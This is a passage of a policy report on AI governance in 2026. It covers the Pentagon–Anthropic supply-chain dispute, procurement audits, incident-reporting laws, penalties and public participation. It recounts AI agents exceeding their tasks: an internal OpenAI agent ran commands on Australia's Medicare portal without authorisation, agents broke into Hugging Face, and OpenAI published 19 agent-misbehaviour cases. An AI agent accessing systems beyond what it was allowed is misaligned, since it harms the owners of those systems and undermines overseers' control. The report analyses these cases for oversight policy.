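The British law also gives suppliers more warning. A minister who wants to ban a company from public contracts must first investigate and notify it, and the company then has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic much faster. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not have unfolded this way in Europe.

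### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received clearance to support top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. The company's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

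In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential rather than dangerous and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

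Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to switch. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, was still negotiating with Amodei and emailed him, "I think we are very close here".

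Hegseth had relied on two laws with different routes of appeal, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures later that month. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law while it heard the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

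The two courts then reached nearly opposite conclusions:

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| Was there a risk? | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Claude's restrictions left the Pentagon unsure it would work when needed |
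| Why did officials act? | To punish criticism of the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to respond |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

The difference comes partly from the wording of the laws, since an honest supplier is hard to describe as an adversary but is certainly a "person". The courts also read similar facts differently. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin found that in one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial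 version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

The appeals court split 2–1. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

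Both rulings were still in force at the start of December 2026, as far as the public record shows. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. The Pentagon has been moving away from Claude anyway. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, it expected in September to move its classified work off Claude by October, about seven months after the ban, which suggests that switching takes months even for a customer in a hurry.

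### Who should limit military use?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them, not companies, answer for military decisions. Commanders also can't stop during an operation to ask a supplier's permission. Michael said that Anthropic had expected the department to call in real time for exceptions to Anthropic's limits, although Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

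Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets without a person involved, and that surveillance law predates AI that can assemble a detailed picture of someone from scattered data. The first argument is a technical claim that a developer is well placed to make and a customer can test, so a contract could forbid the use until the model passes an agreed test. The second concerns what the state may do to its citizens. A supplier's terms of service are a poor place to decide that, because the next supplier may not ask for the same terms.

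OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day of Trump's ban. According to the company, the agreement bars using its models for mass domestic surveillance, and for directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a memo to staff. The limit on weapons depends heavily on department policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can also rewrite that policy on its own. A limit in a statute would bind every supplier and every defense secretary, so Congress seems the right body to set it. Until it does, a developer's refusal is one of the few outside checks on these uses.

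### Can a customer punish a supplier?

A customer may stop buying. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. The dispute is over what more the government could do.

Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company presented unrebutted evidence that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Government lawyers later retreated from Hegseth's ban on all dealings between military contractors and Anthropic, and told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

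The appeals court has a fair point about what the timing suggests about motive. According to the passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and acted only when negotiations broke down. But even if the refusal was the whole cause, the Pentagon could have dealt with it by ending the contract. Both laws allow exclusion only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and Lin found nothing in the record about which ones the Pentagon had considered.

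Other developers can see that a company that keeps a safety limit may lose far more than the contract in question. Employees of OpenAI and Google and several technology trade associations supported Anthropic in court. It would be hard to tell whether the example has discouraged any company from asking for limits, because a developer that drops a condition before negotiations start leaves no dispute to report.

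### Requiring an audit before purchase

Governments could refuse to buy a frontier model unless an outside auditor has examined its developer. The cost is manageable for large contracts. Brundage et al. estimate that the most limited kind of audit costs at most $600,000, which is 0.3% of a $200 million agreement. For a small firm selling a $500,000 product built on someone else's model, the same audit could cost more than the sale. Governments should therefore require only one audit per developer or model and have every agency use the same report.

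Cloud services already work roughly this way. Under a federal programme called FedRAMP, an accredited assessor checks a service's security and many agencies can rely on the result. But in 2019, 15 of 24 agencies told the GAO that they had sometimes used cloud services without the required FedRAMP approval. The Pentagon trusted its contractors to protect sensitive data as their contracts required. Its inspector general found in 2019 that they were not doing so consistently, but the department began phasing in outside assessments only in November 2025.

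A government buyer can fix two weaknesses of the Illinois audit law by choosing the auditor itself and insisting on reading the full report. Waivers are a harder problem, because officials will be most tempted to skip the audit for the newest and most capable model, which probably needs it most. Officials could also use a vague standard against a company they disliked, as critics say they did with Anthropic. Publishing the standard and every waiver, and letting a rejected supplier appeal, would reduce both risks. On those terms, the audit requirement looks worth adopting for large deployments, starting with limited audits because there are too few auditors for deeper ones.

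### Customer, tester and shareholder

An agency that relies on a model has reason to hope that testers find nothing wrong with it. The National Security Agency (NSA) began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, according to news reports cited in the Northern District of California's order. At the time, the government was defending its claim that Anthropic endangered national security. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered". If testers found a serious flaw in Mythos, restricting it could disrupt the NSA's own work.

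A government that depends on a model also learns about its faults, because staff who use it every day notice problems that a two-week test would miss. The government can more easily act on what they learn if it keeps a second supplier ready and lets testers report to somebody who doesn't run the systems being tested.

Owning shares in a developer would give the government a stronger conflict of interest than being its customer. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants the government had already awarded, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials were also considering stakes in defence contractors. If the government took 10% of an AI developer worth $800 billion, a test result that lowered the developer's value by 5% would reduce the value of the government's stake by $4 billion, which is 400 times the yearly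 budget of the US testing centre. The centre is also part of the Commerce Department, so the secretary who oversees the testers could be managing the shares as well.

Public ownership is attractive because taxpayers would share in the profits of an industry that may take some of their jobs. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. A fund with independent managers and shares in hundreds of companies would lose little from one bad test result. But if a department held a large stake in a single developer, the testers would need to work outside that department and have a legal right to publish their results without its approval.

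## Incident reports, investigations and penalties

Tests, audits and contract terms are meant to prevent harm. When they fail, someone has to detect the problem, warn the people affected and report it to an authority. Investigators then have to find the cause and publish their findings, and a court or regulator may order a remedy or penalty. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice and another four to tell the agency that ran the site.

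People need different information at different times after an incident. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. The owner of a breached server needs to know within hours which flaw to repair, but has little use for an account of how the developer trained the model. A regulator trying to prevent the next breach needs that account but can wait a few weeks for it. Requiring a single complete report gives a company an excuse to delay the warning until it has finished the analysis.

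### What developers must report

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Much the same | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
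| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

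New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The deadlines in the EU's code of practice run from the day a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. The developer then has to update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

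California's reporting deadlines are reasonable, but its definition of a reportable incident is very narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury. If an AI agent broke into 50 companies, the developer would not have to report it as long as nobody was injured and the damage was less than $1 billion. Californians can't get the reports through public-records requests, though the state will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

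None of these rules requires a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's model broke into its systems. Data protection laws often don't fill this gap, because they require whoever held the data to report the breach, and they may not know it happened.

### Employees who report problems

A developer's staff are usually the first to learn of an incident that the company would prefer to keep quiet. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger or a breach of the law. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not necessarily reports of dangerous conduct that is legal. SB 53 also requires large developers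 to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

New York's law has no whistleblower rules of its own, so employees there also depend on general employment law. The EU protects more people. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it applies to contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act within a few months or the public is in imminent danger.

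Employees who speak out need legal protection partly because companies have tried to silence them. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within days OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements and released former staff from them. No regulator had to act, but the public found out only because somebody leaked the documents.

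### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency's statistics portal lets anyone look up figures on medical spending. Most of what happened can be reconstructed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the minister for government services gave to parliament on 23 November 2026. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

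| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber defence agency |
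| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI had given an ordinary research task about medical spending to an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

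OpenAI discovered the breach only because it reviewed its records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned to warn people even with partial information.

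OpenAI also missed an easier chance to disclose the breach. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met its chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays this from The Guardian. It isn't clear whether Altman knew of the breach at the time.

### Which rule would have saved time

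The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident, and the email followed 29 days later. The remaining nine days passed within the Australian government.

No reporting duty seems to have applied to OpenAI. Australia's privacy law puts the duty on the organisation that holds the personal information, and its critical infrastructure law puts it on the owner of the system. Both laws require the victim of a breach to report it, and OpenAI was the intruder. California's SB 53 covers OpenAI, but nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so the breach probably didn't meet any of the law's reporting triggers. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches comes closest to applying, but OpenAI could have argued that a breach in Australia by an internal agent, which did little harm, was not a serious incident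 under European law.

If a rule had required notice to the victim within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before it was sent on 10 September. California's 15-day deadline, if it covered more kinds of incident, would have brought the email forward by two weeks. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when the company hadn't yet noticed the incident. Only better monitoring of agents during training and testing, where METR found gaps that summer, could have done that.

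OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. If the rule had also required a call to a national duty officer, the cyber coordinator could have known on 10 September instead of 19 September. The most useful legal change therefore seems to be a duty to notify the victim and a single national contact within 72 hours, with a fuller report later. It would have cut the total delay from 92 days to about 57.

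(Australian officials aren't quick reporters themselves. Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026) appeared while the government was criticising OpenAI for a delay of about the same length.)

### Australia's response

OpenAI apologised to Australia on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also set up a local taskforce on cyber risks from AI, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the hearing on 6 October, the count of federal and state websites its models had accessed had reached at least five.

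Kwon flew from the United States to appear at the hearing of the joint select committee on AI, whose chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Altman did not appear, as Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Australian committees can summon witnesses, but they have no practical way to enforce a summons against somebody who stays abroad. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting.

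The government also commissioned a rapid review. The prime minister's department ran it with several other bodies, including Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia therefore helped to review a response in which its own handling of the email was part of the problem. This needn't have biased the result, and the review did criticise the government's procedures. But an outside investigator might have found it less awkward to judge the five days the agency took to confirm the flaw after receiving the email.

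On 10 November ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the rest of the text. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested this was for national security reasons. The full text is now public. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Because officials weren't sure whether this incident was something new, they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

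The review's recommendations are in tension. It recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. It also recommends staff exchanges with frontier developers and encouraging those companies to set up research in Australia, which it expects to give the government more leverage. This could instead reduce the government's leverage, because a country that fines a company risks losing its research centre.

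Ministers went further than the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that they promised a dedicated regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks or don't report cyber incidents rapidly. The recommendations themselves create no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted, although the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) makes the changes sound settled. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

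Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. Hacking offences usually require someone to intend the unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have done so. The review therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Britain and Australia already use this kind of offence against bribery. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, but a court would have to decide which steps were reasonable, and there are few agreed standards for containing an agent.

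### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest in demanding answers from developers. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating the two companies. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a source who spoke to Axios, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

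A company can ask the FTC to narrow such a demand, and the agency has to go to court if the company refuses to comply. OpenAI told Stanciuc that it would "engage constructively" (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs models. The FTC had announced no findings by early December.

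The law limits what the inquiry can achieve. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can ask whether a company's advertising matched what the company knew about its agents. That authority is poorly suited to a break-in at an organisation that never bought the product. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

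FTC investigations are also confidential, and many end without a public explanation. In 2023 the agency sent OpenAI a long demand for information about false statements by ChatGPT and a data leak, and two years later it had announced no result. The FTC is also not very independent of the White House. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chairman helps lead the task force on the September accord. The documents the agency collects could still be the most complete record of the 2026 incidents that any government holds.

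### Legislatures and auditors

Congress could subpoena the US testing centre's officials and documents or attach conditions to its budget, but it has hardly used these powers. ABC News reported that some members began asking about the centre's missing reports in August, but they got no public answer. A subpoena usually needs the support of a committee's chair or majority, and the president's party controlled both chambers throughout 2026. If officials defy a subpoena, Congress normally has to ask the Justice Department to prosecute them, and that department also answers to the president.

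In May 2024, Britain's House of Commons science committee ended an inquiry into AI governance by asking the government to name any developers that had refused to give the new AI Safety Institute access to their models, and to publish their reasons. Parliament dissolved for an election two days later, and the government does not appear to have published such a list since.

Commons committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, and ministers normally reply to their reports within two months. These powers are weak against anyone willing to ignore them. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg refused to give evidence to one committee on Facebook's use of data, and faced no penalty. But that November the committee was able to obtain some of Facebook's internal documents because the head of another company, which held them and was suing Facebook, was visiting London. The committee sent an officer of Parliament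 to his hotel, obtained the documents and published about 250 pages.

Public audit offices are better at following up. The Government Accountability Office has a legal right to federal agencies' records, so it could examine why the testing centre has been silent if a committee asked. Britain's National Audit Office reported on AI in government in March 2024, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee then questioned officials about it. A year later the committee found that departments had published only 33 records of the algorithms they use, although the government had told them to publish. These auditors examine how officials spend money and carry out policy, and they can rarely inspect a company's records unless it has a public contract.

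### Courts and the press

Courts can force a company or a government to hand over documents, and they do so in public more often than the FTC does. The litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon revealed emails that no committee had obtained. But somebody with a legal injury has to sue first. In the Medicare case the direct damage was minor, so any compensation might not cover the cost of suing.

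Journalists supplied much of the early public record on the Medicare breach, although they have no power to compel disclosure. Australia's ABC obtained OpenAI's email, and The Guardian pieced together the dates. Documents released later at the request of a single senator, Fatima Payman, showed that government staff had worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, a concern that neither OpenAI nor ministers had reason to publicize.

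### Nineteen published cases

Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The two figures may be consistent, since one case can involve several organisations, but outsiders can't match the notifications to the cases. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents.

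OpenAI's descriptions of the 19 cases let other developers look for the same behaviour in their own agents. California would have required a report on a case only if it caused an injury or involved a catastrophic risk, and the public would not have seen that report.

Because the list is voluntary, though, OpenAI decides what counts as misbehaviour, when to publish and what to leave out. Readers don't know how many tasks the agents carried out, so they can't calculate a rate or tell whether the problem is growing. A developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes 19 cases also looks worse than one that never searches. A mandatory scheme could apply one definition to every developer, require them all to search their records, and penalise false reports. To improve on OpenAI's voluntary list, it would need much wider reporting triggers than California's, and at least some of the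 results would have to be published.

### Do penalties make companies hide incidents?

A developer that finds an incident before anyone else can conceal it. Suppose disclosure would cost $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and a concealed incident has a 10% chance of coming out anyway. If it does, the company pays the same $10 million plus a penalty for concealment. On average, concealment costs a tenth of that total, so the penalty must exceed $90 million to make disclosure cheaper. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is far too low. The EU's maximum of 3% of yearly revenue would be enough for a company with revenue above about $3 billion.

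A fine for the incident itself gives the company more reason to conceal it. If the company also had to pay $5 million for the break-in, disclosure would cost $15 million, and the penalty for concealment would have to rise above $135 million. The complaint that punishment discourages candour is therefore right about fines for the incident, but not about penalties for concealing it. As with lax auditors, raising the chance of discovery helps more than raising the penalty. If employees could safely report a cover-up and the chance of discovery rose from 10% to 50%, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough in the original example.

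For half a century, aviation has tried to separate the two kinds of punishment. In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane later crashed.

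The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, then send out warnings. A pilot who reports within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension if the mistake was not deliberate, involved no crime or accident, and followed five years without a violation. The scheme has received more than two million reports, but they can't show how common a problem is because reporting is voluntary.

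Denmark provides more direct evidence on candour. A 2001 law required aviation staff to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected those who reported promptly, except in cases such as gross negligence. Failing to report remained an offence. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote that the company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other roughly tripled, presumably because controllers had not reported many such cases before. This is one company's account, and the new scheme also covered a wider range of events, but such a large increase is hard to explain without the lower risk of punishment.

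Regulators could apply the Danish combination to AI. A developer would not be fined for a minor, unintended break-in if it warned the victim within 72 hours and fixed the cause, but it would face a large fine if it stayed silent. The protection would not cover reckless conduct or serious harm, just as it does not cover accidents in aviation. Confidentiality would be harder to copy. There are about five frontier developers, compared with many thousands of pilots, so a few technical details could reveal which company a report came from. The regulator might have to give up on hiding companies' identities and protect only the employees who report.

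### What say the public has between elections

Ordinary people can request government records, comment on draft rules and complain to regulators. California's SB 53 requires the state to let the public report critical safety incidents. None of these routes obliges a developer to change anything, and officials do not have to follow the comments they receive. More than 10,000 people and organisations responded when the White House asked for ideas for its 2025 AI Action Plan, but it did not explain publicly which comments had changed the plan.

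A British consultation on AI and copyright seems to have had more effect. In December 2024 the government proposed, as its preferred option, letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. It received more than 11,500 responses. Among those who used the online form, 3% supported that option and 88% wanted a licence to be required in every case. Ministers later stopped calling the opt-out their preferred option. Respondents chose to take part, and many earned their living from creative work, so the percentages don't represent the country as a whole. Well-known musicians were also campaigning at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the consultation itself achieved.

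Surveys of representative samples are better evidence of what the public wants. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, published a survey of about 3,500 people in the UK. In it, 72% said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. And 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Britain's AI Security Institute does not have this power. A survey can't show how people would weigh that power against slower access to useful products, because most respondents spend only a few seconds on each question.

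Longer exercises let people make more specific decisions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. A small model trained on the public's rules performed about as well as one trained on the company's and showed less bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The participants changed a commercial product, but Anthropic chose the subject and decided which of their rules to adopt.
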